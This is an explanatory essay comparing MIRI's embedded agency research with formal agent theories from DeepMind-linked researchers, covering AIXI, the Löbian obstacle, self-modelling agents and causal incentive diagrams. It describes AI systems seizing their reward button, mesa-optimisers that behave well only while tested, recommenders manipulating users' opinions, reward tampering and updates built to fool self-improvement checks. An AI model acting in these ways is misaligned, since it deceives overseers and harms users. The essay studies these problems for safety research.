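# Google DeepMind researchers' formal theories of agents, compared with MIRI's embedded agency

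## What embedded agency is and why MIRI studies it

Embedded agency is the study of agents that are part of the environment they act on. An agent here is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a robot, or a piece of software. All real agents are embedded. A cleaning robot, for example, is in the room it cleans, runs on hardware that can overheat, and has far too little memory to describe the room atom by atom. The standard mathematical theory of rational agents instead treats the agent as separate from its environment, with only actions and observations passing between them.

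The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, built a research programme around this mismatch. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by the MIRI researchers Demski and Garrabrant, is the fullest statement of that programme. They first published the material in 2018 as a series of online posts, including *Decision Theory* (2018). Researchers with links to Google DeepMind have also written formal theories of agents, some of them before *Embedded Agency*, and those theories treat the boundary between agent and world quite differently.

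### AIXI and the dualistic framework

Demski and Garrabrant call the standard picture "dualistic", and their main example is AIXI, an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined. At each time step $k$ AIXI sends out an action $a_k$ and gets back an observation $o_k$ and a numerical reward $r_k$. This goes on until a final step $m$. AIXI chooses its action by the rule

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \dots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \dots + r_m] \sum_{q:\, U(q,\, a_1 \dots a_m) = o_1 r_1 \dots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

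The formula is easiest to read from the right. $U$ is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and each $q$ is a program that might be the environment. The last sum adds up the weights of all programs that would output exactly the observations and rewards $o_1 r_1 \dots o_m r_m$ in response to the actions $a_1 \dots a_m$. A program $\ell(q)$ bits long has weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one. AIXI multiplies this sum by the total reward from now to step $m$, then works back from step $m$ to the present, summing over what it might observe and taking the best action at each step. AIXI learns only by dropping programs from the last sum when they contradict what it has already seen.

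The agent assumes the world is some computer program, treats shorter programs as more likely, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward, assuming it will keep choosing well.

AIXI cannot itself be one of those programs. Computing the last sum requires knowing what every possible program outputs, including programs that run forever and output nothing. Alan Turing proved that no program can settle such questions in general (the halting problem), so no program computes AIXI. Since AIXI's hypotheses are all programs, they can describe a world that contains a computer or a crude approximation of AIXI, but not one that contains AIXI itself.

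Demski and Garrabrant say this is not a complaint that AIXI is impractical. They defend studying an abstract model that nobody will ever run because it explains something about the models people do run. They also grant, as AIXI's critics often do not, that its predictions hold up even if the world is not a program. On the usual logarithmic measure of error, a rival predictor whose program is 100 bits long can beat AIXI by at most 100 bits in total, however many predictions the two make.

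The existing proofs that AIXI, or a randomised variant of it, acts well all assume "realizability", meaning that the agent gives the true environment some weight among its hypotheses from the start. AIXI satisfies this for computable worlds by being vastly bigger than any of them. An agent inside the world can't do that, so the theory defines rational action only for agents that could not exist in the worlds they reason about.

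### Alexei, Emmy and the four subproblems

Demski and Garrabrant explain the difference with two characters. The first, Alexei, is the kind of agent that AIXI describes well. He is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller, so for him the game is a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. He never has to think about his own brain, because it isn't in the game.

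Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change, and four things follow.

- She has no well-defined input and output channels. The world might contain a copy of her, for instance, and then it is unclear which events count as her action.
- She is smaller than her environment.
- She can reason about herself and improve herself.
- She consists of the same kind of parts as everything around her.

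These features overlap. For example, an embedded agent can improve itself because it is made of parts. The four research problems that Demski and Garrabrant draw from these features also overlap.

**Decision theory** concerns how Emmy can choose at all. Alexei can compare the outputs of a function for different inputs. Emmy will take only one action, and if she knows her own workings well enough, she may be able to prove which. The "five-and-ten problem" shows how this can go wrong. An agent can take a \$5 bill or a \$10 bill and cares only about money. It searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the 5 I get $x$, and if I take the 10 I get $y$". If it finds one with $x$ greater than $y$, it takes the 5, and otherwise it takes the 10. With enough time to search, this agent always takes the \$5.

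Let $P$ be the statement "if I take the \$5 I get \$5, and if I take the \$10 I get \$0". If $P$ has a proof, the agent will find it and take the \$5. The first half of $P$ is then true. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't take the \$10, and in logic an if-statement with a false condition is always true. So a proof of $P$ would make $P$ true, and the agent can prove this. By Löb's theorem, whenever one can prove "if $P$ is provable, then $P$", one can prove $P$. The agent therefore finds a proof of $P$ and takes the \$5.

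More thought doesn't fix the error, and adding uncertainty often doesn't either, because an agent that is 95% sure it faces this choice can reason the same way about the case where it does. Forcing the agent to act at random now and then works better, because it then sees what happens when it takes the other action. But it sees only what happens when it takes that action unpredictably. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an applicant for a job as a security guard, whose interviewer can read the applicant's source code. The applicant might get away with a single random theft, even though the interviewer would reject an applicant with a settled policy of stealing.

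**Embedded world-models** concerns belief. Bayesian learning starts with a set of possible worlds that includes the true one, and discards those that the evidence contradicts. Emmy can't store even one complete description of her world, so her set leaves out the true world, and her beliefs may keep switching between wrong hypotheses forever. The world can also react to her model of it. If she has to map a road that is still under construction, and the builders will look at her map and deliberately build something different, no map she draws can be accurate.

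Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano made progress on this in 2015 by devising "reflective oracles". These are imaginary devices that answer questions about programs that themselves consult the oracle, and that answer at random when any definite answer would contradict itself. An agent with such an oracle can reason about other agents of its own kind as ordinary parts of the environment. But it still needs unlimited computing power, so unlike Emmy, it is hardly smaller than its world.

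The problem of **robust delegation** arises because Emmy can build a successor smarter than herself, or become one. She has to trust it without being able to predict its actions, since a successor she could fully predict would add little. An agent that acts only on proofs also cannot prove that a successor using the same proof system is trustworthy (the "Löbian obstacle").

Passing on a goal to an agent is also hard. If AIXI's programmers reward it by pressing a button, its best plan is to seize the button. In 2011 Daniel Dewey proposed an agent that scores its plans by its estimate of what is valuable instead of by the reward signal it will receive, and Demski and Garrabrant say this change removes the problem. But an agent that estimates value from what people want could make its job easier by giving them a drug that makes them want only the drug.

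**Subsystem alignment** is about conflict inside the agent. A powerful search for solutions may find a program that pursues a goal of its own and behaves well only while it is being tested. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the difficulty with a toy case. We want a program that prints 1 forever, a single 0 would be a catastrophe, and we can't read the code. Some programs of length $L$ print 1s for a while and then print a 0. To be certain that ours isn't one of them, we have to watch it past the point where the slowest of them prints its 0, and that waiting time grows with $L$ faster than any computable function. Averaging over all programs of that length, instead of taking the worst case, doesn't make the growth any more manageable. The argument assumes that we can't inspect the program at all, so it applies less to a system whose workings we partly understand, and Demski and Garrabrant want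 that kind of understanding.

### MIRI's reasons and the main objection

MIRI earlier justified such work on practical grounds. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) presented decision theory as necessary for aligning smarter-than-human systems with human interests. Demski and Garrabrant organize largely the same problems differently, but present them as "an *intellectual puzzle*, and not as an *instrumental strategy*". They compare the work to science rather than engineering because it works forward from what is confusing, while most alignment research works backward from what a system must do.

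They worry that our basic concepts of agency are wrong, because those concepts break once the agent is inside the world, and that developers may build powerful systems while still thinking in those terms. They doubt that the field will clear up the confusion by default as it makes AI more capable. They don't link each puzzle directly to a particular failure, and they specifically reject one natural reading of the five-and-ten problem, that a future machine will be "bad at counterfactuals" and cause a disaster that way.

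MIRI's researchers say they are motivated partly by curiosity, but they also hope their insights will accumulate until the alignment problem becomes more manageable. I think this makes the programme hard for outsiders to judge. If the puzzles aren't tied to specific failures, a failure in a real system can't show that any of them mattered.

Rob Bensinger gave MIRI's reasons in similar terms in *Comment on decision theory*, and a machine-learning researcher replied with the most direct objection. The researcher argued that the first powerful AI systems may look nothing like the good reasoners MIRI studies, in which case the theory won't apply to them, and that the theory is hard enough that it may not be ready in time. For understanding systems like AlphaGo (DeepMind's Go program) and OpenAI Five (which played the video game Dota 2), the researcher considered ordinary machine learning more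 useful than MIRI's work on decisions or on reasoning about mathematics. The researcher found it plausible that systems much more powerful than humans would require MIRI's kind of understanding, but expected weaker ones to come first. Direct work on machine-learning techniques could make those weaker systems safe, and they could then help solve the deeper problems.

Bensinger writes that MIRI saw counterfactuals and coordination as anomalies in our understanding of what good reasoning is, and was not trying to make AI systems "decision-theoretic". Demski and Garrabrant agree that someone could build powerful AI without the theory, since evolution produced human brains by brute-force search with no understanding of any of this. They want developers to be able to analyse such a system and have grounds for confidence in how it will behave.

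Another commenter offered a better historical parallel, pointing out that probability theory and game theory had a lot to do with how people came to build AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, even though nobody would find either theory inside it by looking for a perfect reasoner. The objector agreed that embedded agency could matter in the same way if it succeeded, but said this would be surprising if powerful AI was close.

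That reply seems to me the strong part of the objection. In its answer, MIRI explains how a theory can be useful to people whose systems don't implement it, but doesn't address whether the theory will be ready before the systems are built.

### What became of the work at MIRI

MIRI's leaders came to hold a similar view about timing. From 2013, MIRI had focused on agent foundations, the wider programme that includes embedded agency. By MIRI's account, it moved its main effort to more engineering-heavy research in 2017, and at the end of 2020 Nate Soares wrote that this newer effort had "largely failed". MIRI began scaling back its alignment research around then and turned towards public warning and governance in 2023, according to MIRI (2024). MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) named broad public communication and policy change as the new top priority, with some continued support for technical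 research.

The Agent Foundations team, including Garrabrant, left MIRI at the end of June 2024. MIRI explained that Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had grown pessimistic about this type of work producing significant results in the time available. MIRI's leadership had considered giving the team a new focus or hosting it as an independent group with its own restricted funding, but decided against both. The researchers planned to continue their work independently. Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that MIRI had "eliminated" the team and that he had no funding more than a month later.

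MIRI did not accept the objector's other claim, that ordinary machine-learning methods could make the first powerful systems safe. It concluded that no technical approach was likely to succeed in time, and began to campaign for an international halt to frontier AI development.

In December 2025 MIRI (2025) described a communications team, a governance team and "a small amount of in-house technical alignment research". One employee, commenting on MIRI's fundraiser in a personal capacity, still called the Agent Foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" and said that many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026), an update from June, lists a daily AI news service, media appearances and six papers on technical governance, but no work on agent foundations. MIRI's posts from autumn 2026 are about the danger of superintelligence and what governments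 should do. MIRI's embedded agency programme is therefore over, though the problems it studied remain open.

### The researchers linked to DeepMind

"DeepMind" is a loose label for the other side of the comparison, because some of the work was done elsewhere. "Space-Time Embedded Intelligence", a 2012 paper by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, presents a framework in which the environment itself stores and computes the agent. Orseau was then at AgroParisTech and INRA, French institutions for agricultural and life sciences, and Ring was at IDSIA, an AI institute in Switzerland. Orseau joined DeepMind later.

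The work on causal influence diagrams has a closer connection. These diagrams are graphs that show what an agent has reason to observe or control. Tom Everitt of DeepMind and Ryan Carey of the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) founded what became the Causal Incentives Working Group in late 2020. According to FHI, its other members came from Oxford and the University of Toronto. Hutter, who invented AIXI, co-wrote one of the group's first four papers. *Discovering Agents* (2022), which offers a causal definition of an agent, grew out of this research.

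These theories are "alternatives" to embedded agency only in the sense that one can compare how well they handle Emmy's situation. Orseau and Ring wrote six years before Demski and Garrabrant's posts, so they can't have been responding to them. Demski and Garrabrant treat the other researchers as contributors to a shared problem. They credit Orseau and Ring with a way of thinking about agents smaller than their world. They also draw on a 2017 paper by Everitt, Orseau, Hutter and others for the "important point" that an agent can learn correct values from partly corrupted feedback if the feedback about each situation comes from outside that situation.

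## Space-time embedded intelligence and MIRI's reply to it

In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), Orseau and Ring set out to find an equation whose solution would be a program for a generally intelligent machine in the real world. They built it from two older definitions of intelligence, both of which place the agent outside its environment.

### From Legg's measure to space-time embedding

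Shane Legg's universal intelligence measure scores an agent by the reward it can expect across all computable environments, weighted towards simple ones as in AIXI:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\nu}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy, $V^{\pi}_{\nu}$ is its expected total reward in environment $\nu$, and $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes $\nu$. AIXI gets the highest possible score. But the measure doesn't account for how much computation an agent needs, and a machine built to match AIXI would compute forever without acting.

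Stuart Russell's "bounded optimality", from 1995, defines the best agent for a particular computer as the program with the highest expected utility among those the computer can run. At each step the program runs for a fixed time, say 0.01 seconds, and if it hasn't produced an action by then, the computer takes a default one. Slow thinking can therefore lower the agent's expected utility, but the computer is still outside the world, so nothing can damage it.

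Orseau and Ring first combine the two definitions and let the program output its own next version along with each action. Then they move the agent's code and memory into the environment, which they call space embedding. The agent now only proposes its next version, and the environment determines the actual one. For example, a robot might propose to leave its program unchanged, but an engineer installs an update or a collision wipes half its memory. The agent no longer needs separate channels for actions and observations, because the environment can write anything directly into its memory.

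If the environment can read an agent's code, no agent can do as well as every other agent in every environment, even in the long run, because for any given agent, some environment always gives that agent zero reward and all others the full reward.

A space-embedded agent still runs on an unlimited computer outside its environment. In space-time embedding, the environment itself computes the agent, just as physics carries out a laptop's calculations, so the agent gets only as much computation as the environment provides. Orseau and Ring can therefore drop the explicit time limit. The agent might also improve the hardware it runs on, a possibility AIXI cannot represent.

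### The equation and the heart example

The final definition is

$$\pi^* := \arg\max_{\pi_1 \in \Pi^{\tilde l}} V(\pi_1), \qquad V(\pi_{<t}) := \sum_{\pi_t \in \Pi} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

- $\pi_t$ is the policy at step $t$, which here means the whole state of the agent's code and memory. $\Pi$ is the set of all policies, and $\Pi^{\tilde l}$ contains those of at most $\tilde l$ bits.
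- $\rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})$ is the probability that the environment turns the agent into $\pi_t$, given all its earlier states.
- $u(\pi_{1:t})$ is the utility of the history up to step $t$, between 0 and 1.
- $\gamma_t$ is the weight on step $t$. The weights add up to 1.

Of all the starting programs short enough to write, the formula selects the one with the highest total utility across the futures the environment might produce from it, with each future weighted by its probability.

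Only the starting program has a length limit, $\tilde l$, which represents the number of bits the programmers are willing to write. Without a limit, the best program might be infinitely long, because nobody yet knows anything about the environment and a longer program can prepare for more possibilities. After the agent starts, the environment determines its size, and it can grow if it finds more memory.

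Orseau and Ring illustrate the definition with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed local rule, as in Conway's Game of Life. The agent starts as a square of cells, and a pattern inside the square is its "heart". Utility is 1 at each step while the heart survives and 0 afterwards. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, can destroy the heart.

We can put numbers on this. Let the weight on step $t$ be $(1/2)^t$, let the heart be intact at step 1, and let it survive each later step with probability $s$. The program's value is then

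$$V = \tfrac12 + \tfrac{s}{4} + \tfrac{s^2}{8} + \dots = \frac{1}{2-s}$$

A program with $s = 0.5$ scores 0.67, one with $s = 0.9$ scores 0.91, and one whose heart never fails scores 1. (Read strictly, the equation starts adding at step 2, which takes 0.5 off every score and leaves the ranking unchanged.)

The score depends only on $s$, so a thick wall of inert cells that stops gliders does as well as a clever program that dodges them equally often. The agent also does not need to represent its utility function internally.

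### What the equation leaves open

The example assumes a value for $s$, but in a real case $s$ depends on the environment, which the designers don't know. Suppose program A survives each step with probability 0.9 on a quiet grid and 0.2 on a crowded one, while program B survives with probability 0.6 on both. A scores 0.91 on the quiet grid and 0.56 on the crowded one, and B scores 0.71 on either. A is better only if the grid has more than about a 45% chance of being quiet, and the equation provides no way to work out that chance.

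Orseau and Ring admit that "we greatly lack insight into $\rho$". *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) attributes this to the framework making no assumption about what the agent observes, which leaves nothing to calculate $\rho$ from. Leuenberger (2017), in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, defined $\rho$ using AIXI's preference for short programs, updated on the agent's present state of mind. This completes the equation in theory, but Leuenberger concedes that efficient approximations would need a new line of research.

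The framework also leaves the agent's spatial boundary undefined, although it specifies exactly when the agent begins. The heart can drift out of its original square, and from then on $\pi_t$ just describes whichever part of the environment the utility function depends on. If utility counts the live cells on the whole grid, $\pi_t$ covers the whole grid. Orseau and Ring regard this ambiguity as a strength, because it lets researchers ask formally what an agent is and when it dies.

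Even someone who knew $\rho$ exactly would have no method for finding the best program. A limit of only 100 bits allows about $2.5 \times 10^{30}$ candidate programs.

In MIRI's *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2013 interview, Orseau responded to people who found the framework too general or too difficult. The framework can describe stones as well as agents, but Orseau thought this generality reflected the real world. If an AI can copy itself and spread across many machines, there may be no single entity with inputs and outputs. To the complaint about difficulty, Orseau answered, "don't blame the framework, blame the real world". Orseau thought the framework probably had little relevance to applied machine learning but was very important for research on artificial general intelligence (AGI). Orseau also conceded that the dualistic framework is quite safe to use as long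 as we can treat the agent's brain as unbreakable and unaffected by drugs, heat and ageing.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, grant that the framework seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little. The heart example supports their doubt, since all the interesting work was in finding $s$, and the equation did not help with that.

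### The Löbian obstacle

An agent that calculates the consequences of its actions changes the world by calculating, so its calculation has to include itself. Orseau and Ring claim that their framework "circumvents this issue entirely". It computes the value of each candidate program and selects the one with the highest value, which will handle self-reference to whatever extent is useful in its environment.

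This works as a definition because a program's value depends on $\rho$, $u$ and $\gamma$, none of which refers to the ranking. But the ranking happens outside the world. Real programmers are inside it, as Orseau and Ring themselves point out, and so is an agent considering a change to its own code.

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, start from Orseau and Ring's agent. They accept that Orseau and Ring's framework fits reality better than the dualistic one, and note that an agent choosing its next version has the same task as the programmers who chose the first. AIXI assumes that its future selves will maximise expected utility, but an agent in Orseau and Ring's framework must treat its successor as part of the environment and needs reasons to believe that it will behave well.

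To study this, Fallenstein and Soares shrink the framework to a single observation and a single action, where the action includes the state in which the agent leaves itself. Rewriting its code and leaving it unchanged are then both ordinary actions. Their version brings back the separate observations and actions that Orseau and Ring had removed. They use a single extra term to cover the chance that the boundary between agent and environment breaks down.

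Their agent has a "suggester-verifier" design:

1. A fallback policy supplies a default action, such as doing nothing.
2. A powerful but untrusted component, the suggester, proposes another action, together with a formal proof that its expected utility is at least as high as the default's.
3. The verifier checks the proof. If it is valid, the agent takes the proposed action, and otherwise it takes the default.

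If the proof system proves only true statements, this agent does at least as well as its fallback policy, whatever the suggester does.

Now suppose the proposed action installs a successor with the same design and the same proof system $T$. Humans could approve it by reasoning that the successor will either take its default action or act on a proof that something else is at least as good. Since the proofs are reliable, the successor will do no worse than its default. To make the same argument, the agent must prove in $T$ that whatever $T$ proves is true.

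$T$ can't prove that statement, because it implies that $T$ never proves a contradiction, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system of this strength can prove that about itself. By Löb's theorem, familiar from the five-and-ten problem, $T$ can prove "if $T$ proves $\varphi$, then $\varphi$" only if it already proves $\varphi$. For the agent to approve the successor by this argument, $T$ would already have to prove that every possible action is at least as good as the successor's default, which would make the default the worst possible policy. The agent therefore has to reject even a successor that differs from it only in running faster, a problem called the Löbian obstacle.

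### The procrastination paradox

Giving the agent an extra axiom that it may trust any successor using the same proof system causes a problem besides the inconsistency, which Fallenstein and Soares show with an example. An agent wants a button pressed at some point and doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or wait until the next step, when it will face the same choice. It reasons that if it waits, then next time it will either press the button or have found a proof that the button will still get pressed later. It concludes that the button will get pressed either way, so it can wait. It reasons the same way at every step and never presses the button.

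An agent that uses ordinary set theory, without the extra axiom, can't complete this argument, so it presses the button. The Löbian obstacle therefore also protects against the paradox, and any good way around the obstacle has to avoid bringing the paradox back. Dropping proofs is not enough to do this, because Fallenstein found almost the same paradox in a system that Paul Christiano and others designed to get past the obstacle using probabilities.

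The button example shows the difference between the two papers. If utility is 1 at every step once someone has pressed the button, and the steps have the halving weights from the heart example, a program that presses at step 1 scores 1, a program that presses at step 3 scores 0.25, and the procrastinator scores 0. Orseau and Ring's ranking adds up the utility that actually results, so it correctly places the procrastinator last. The procrastinator never presses the button because it relies on what its successor will have proved.

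The papers don't conflict, because Orseau and Ring define which program is best, while Fallenstein and Soares ask how an agent inside the world could recognise a good successor. The Löbian obstacle may not affect Orseau and Ring's best program, since that program need not act on proofs. But the claim to have avoided self-reference holds only for the definition. A programmer or program that tries to use the definition from inside the world faces self-reference again.

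### Partial solutions

The simplest repair uses a sequence of proof systems. $T_0$ is standard set theory, and each later system adds the axiom that everything the previous one proves is true. An agent that starts with $T_7$ can approve a successor that uses $T_6$, and so on down to $T_0$, so it can be rewritten at most seven times.

Fallenstein had found something better in 2013, an infinite sequence of reliable systems in which each one trusts the next. The agent can then keep rewriting itself indefinitely. The trust covers only statements that a computer could check case by case, such as "up to time $t$, the AI does not destroy the world" for every $t$, but this is enough for an agent that maximises a discounted sum of computable utilities.

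Ramana Kumar worked on a third approach, "model polymorphism", in which the agent proves an action safe for some number of further steps that the proof system leaves unspecified. Creighton (2019) interviewed Kumar, by then a safety researcher at DeepMind, for *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI*. Kumar's team had tried to build a toy agent of this kind in a simulated environment called Botworld and to prove a theorem about it in HOL, a family of programs that help people write and check formal proofs. He described this as a massive undertaking. The team built much of the necessary infrastructure and learned what a proof and a prototype would take, but completed neither. Fallenstein and Kumar published part of the work in a 2015 paper, which the 2026 survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* cites.

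The obstacle also affects an older design, Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which rewites itself whenever it can prove that doing so is better than carrying on. Fallenstein and Soares point out that the machine can't prove its own proof system is consistent. If the system is inconsistent, it can prove anything, so the machine might by luck approve the best possible policy. The Gödel machine therefore can't prove that any rewrite beats staying as it is. Orseau raised a more practical doubt with MIRI, that searching for a proof about every candidate adds a second enormous search to the first, and suggested that the machine might do better by simulating the future up to some fixed horizon.

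Later work on logic has confirmed the obstacle and looked for ways around it. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once agents can reason about themselves, and presents two consistent replacements. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) considers estimators that weigh arguments short of proof and can revise their conclusions. Löb's theorem doesn't seem to apply to these estimators, so one could plausibly trust itself. However, Christiano's earlier system avoided Löb's theorem and still procrastinated, which is a reason for caution.

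The question has become more practical now that AI agents propose changes to their own code and automated checks determine which are accepted. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, proved that no check that always finishes can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. Their proof constructs an update that runs the check on itself, then performs badly if accepted and well if rejected. The suggester-verifier avoids this problem by rejecting every update that comes without a proof, and the Löbian obstacle shows how much it then has to reject.

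Moser and colleagues also show that a reliable check exists if it only has to evaluate how a limited number of candidates perform within a fixed running time, which is close to what Orseau suggested. But they construct a series of updates in which this limited score rises every time while true performance falls.

### Later versions of AIXI that model themselves

Other researchers kept AIXI but tried to include the agent in its own hypotheses. MIRI did this first, in 2015, with a version that uses reflective oracles. Wyeth and Hutter call it excellent and perhaps underappreciated, though they say it is unclear how an agent with unlimited computing power should treat self-improvement. They also tested a more obvious idea, "joint AIXI", which predicts its own actions and its observations as one sequence. In a world that repeats each action back to the agent, which ordinary AIXI learns easily,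 some sequences of actions make joint AIXI's probability for the correct observations fall to zero. These sequences are uncomputable, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose one.

The most developed version is *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), by Meulemans, Nasser and other Google researchers working with Hutter. The agent's hypotheses are "universes", each of which generates both the agent's actions and everything it observes, so the agent learns about the world from its own actions as well as its observations.

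This matters most when the world contains similar agents. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player 0. A dualistic agent defects, because defecting gives it more whatever the other player does. An embedded agent may instead believe that the other player will make the same choice as it does with probability $q$. Its expected payoff is then $3q$ for cooperating and $q + 5(1-q)$ for defecting, so it cooperates if $q$ is above about 0.71, as it is against an exact copy, where $q$ is 1.

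Such an agent's predictions are guaranteed to become accurate only if its hypotheses include the true universe, which contains the agent, whose behaviour depends on its predictions. Meulemans and colleagues resolve this circularity by proving that a suitable predictor exists, one whose hypotheses include programs that consult the predictor itself. This is an advance on the problem of embedded world-models. Their approach also avoids asking what would happen if a fixed program did something it doesn't do, because the agent is uncertain which program it is.

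A problem related to the five-and-ten problem remains, however. An agent can start out believing that any departure from its usual behaviour would be evidence that it lives in a terrible universe, so it never departs from that behaviour and never tests the belief. The agent is also uncomputable, so it is no closer than AIXI to being smaller than its world. Meulemans and colleagues do not consider agents that rewrite themselves or that the environment rewrites, which was the starting point of the 2012 framework. They list safe self-modification as an open problem, citing Orseau and Ring. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) is closer to that framework, because its environment is a computation that also simulates the agent.

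In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth (2025) considers environments that interfere with the agent. For example, radiation in some rooms of a nuclear disaster site makes a cleaning robot misbehave. AIXI would keep re-entering those rooms, each time planning to behave properly, because it plans its future actions instead of predicting them. Wyeth's agent plans only its next action and predicts the later ones, so it can learn to stay out.

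The drawback is that the agent may not trust itself. If it wants to reach another island and can swim there, it may still refuse to jump into the water because it isn't sure it will choose to swim once it is in. Wyeth offered a proof that an agent with enough trust in itself acts almost optimally, but has since marked the proof as broken.

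## Causal influence diagrams and the analysis of incentives

Orseau and Ring's equation covers anything that could happen to an agent, but nobody can calculate with it. Causal influence diagrams (CIDs) are far less general but far easier to use. A CID takes the agent's options and goal as given and shows which parts of the world the agent has a reason to learn about or influence. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) worked out the theory for an agent that makes a single decision.

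A CID consists of variables joined by arrows that never form a loop. It has three kinds of node:

- Chance nodes, drawn as circles, are facts about the world, such as a user's opinions.
- Decision nodes, drawn as squares, are the agent's choices.
- Utility nodes, drawn as diamonds, are the quantities whose expected total the agent maximises.

An arrow into a chance or utility node means that one variable causally influences another. An arrow into a decision node, called an information link, means that the agent knows the variable at the arrow's tail when it decides. The agent's policy can't depend on any variable without such a link.

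Decision analysts have long used influence diagrams to help people choose well. Everitt and colleagues use them to predict what a machine-learning system will do once training has made it good at its objective. One of their examples is a recommender system that chooses posts for a user and whose utility is the number of clicks. Its diagram has these arrows:

- original opinions → the system's model of those opinions → posts
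- original opinions → later opinions → clicks
- posts → later opinions
- posts → clicks

Suppose the system can show ten calm posts or ten angry ones, and angry posts make the user angry. To use invented numbers, a calm user would click on 4 of the calm posts or 3 of the angry ones, while an angry user would click on 7 of the angry ones. The angry feed gets 7 clicks and the calm feed gets 4, so the best policy is to make the user angry.

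### Four incentives and their tests

A variable has **value of information** if knowing it before deciding could raise the agent's expected utility. One can test for this by adding an arrow from the variable to the decision, then checking whether the variable still carries information about the utility, given the decision and everything else the agent observes.

Information can flow against the arrows as well as along them. Rain causes wet ground, for example, so wet ground is evidence of rain. Under a rule called d-separation, observing a variable in the middle of a path blocks the flow, unless two arrows meet head to head at that variable. In that case the path is already blocked, and observing the variable or one of its effects unblocks it.

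The user's original opinions have value of information because they affect the user's later opinions, which in turn affect the clicks. The system's model of the original opinions also has value of information, but only if the system can't observe those opinions directly, because observing them would block every path from the model to the clicks.

A variable has a **response incentive** if, under every optimal policy, some change to the variable would change the decision. The test is to delete the information links that carry nothing useful, then look for a path along the arrows from the variable to the decision. In the recommender example, such a path runs from the user's original opinions through the model to the posts, so an optimal recommender may have to respond to those opinions.

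A response incentive can be good or bad, depending on the variable. We want a system to respond to its off switch. But a university's grade predictor that uses applicants' high schools as an input can have a response incentive on race, even if race is not an input, because race can affect where people go to school. Without high school as an input, the predictor no longer has this incentive.

A variable has **value of control** if the agent could gain by setting it. It does when, after the same deletions, a path along the arrows leads from the variable to the utility. In the recommender's diagram, every variable except the decision meets this condition, including the user's original opinions, even though the system cannot change them.

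An **instrumental control incentive** requires that the agent can also influence the variable. The test is a path from the decision through the variable to the utility. The later opinions lie on such a path, and so do the clicks at its end. Formally, the incentive exists if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$ and some alternative decision $d$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid \mathrm{pa}^D] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid \mathrm{pa}^D]$$

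Here $\mathrm{pa}^D$ is what the agent observes, and $U_{X_d}$ is the utility if $X$ took the value it would have had under $d$ while everything else followed from the actual decision. The angry feed is best, with 7 clicks. If the user saw it but had the opinions a calm feed would have produced, there would be 3 clicks. The two sides differ, so the recommender has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions.

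Everitt and colleagues prove that all four tests are "sound and complete". A diagram shows only which variables can affect which, and the click numbers are one of infinitely many ways to fill it in. A test is sound if a negative result holds however we fill in the diagram. It is complete if, whenever the result is positive, at least one way of filling in the diagram produces the incentive, so no test based on the arrows alone could rule it out.

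A positive result therefore shows only that an incentive may exist. For example, if angry and calm users clicked equally often, the diagram would still contain the path through their opinions, but the recommender would have no incentive to make anyone angry.

Everitt and colleagues also propose a repair, which is to reward the recommender for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. The diagram then has no path from the posts through the later opinions to the new utility. In the example, the angry feed now scores 3 and the calm feed 4, so the system shows calm posts.

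The repair works only if the separate model predicts what the original user would click on. If its training data include users whom earlier posts have made angry, the old incentive can return through the predictions. One way to avoid this is to train the model on posts offered one at a time. The recommender may still change people's opinions as a side effect, because an instrumental control incentive covers only influence that is a means to utility.

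The tests don't measure how strong an incentive is, and they require a correct diagram. Designers often know much of the diagram, because the causal structure follows from their choice of objective. Longer interactions are harder to analyze. Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe two ways to reduce several decisions to one. An analyst can treat the agent's whole policy as a single decision, or analyze one decision while holding all the others fixed. The first method works only with a single agent, and the second can mislead when the other decision-makers would adapt.

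### Agents that can alter their own reward

An embedded agent may be able to affect the mechanism that rewards it. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) model this in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* by making the reward function a chance node that the agent's actions can affect. They count reward tampering among the issues that Demski and Garrabrant describe, because people often regard the reward process as part of the agent.

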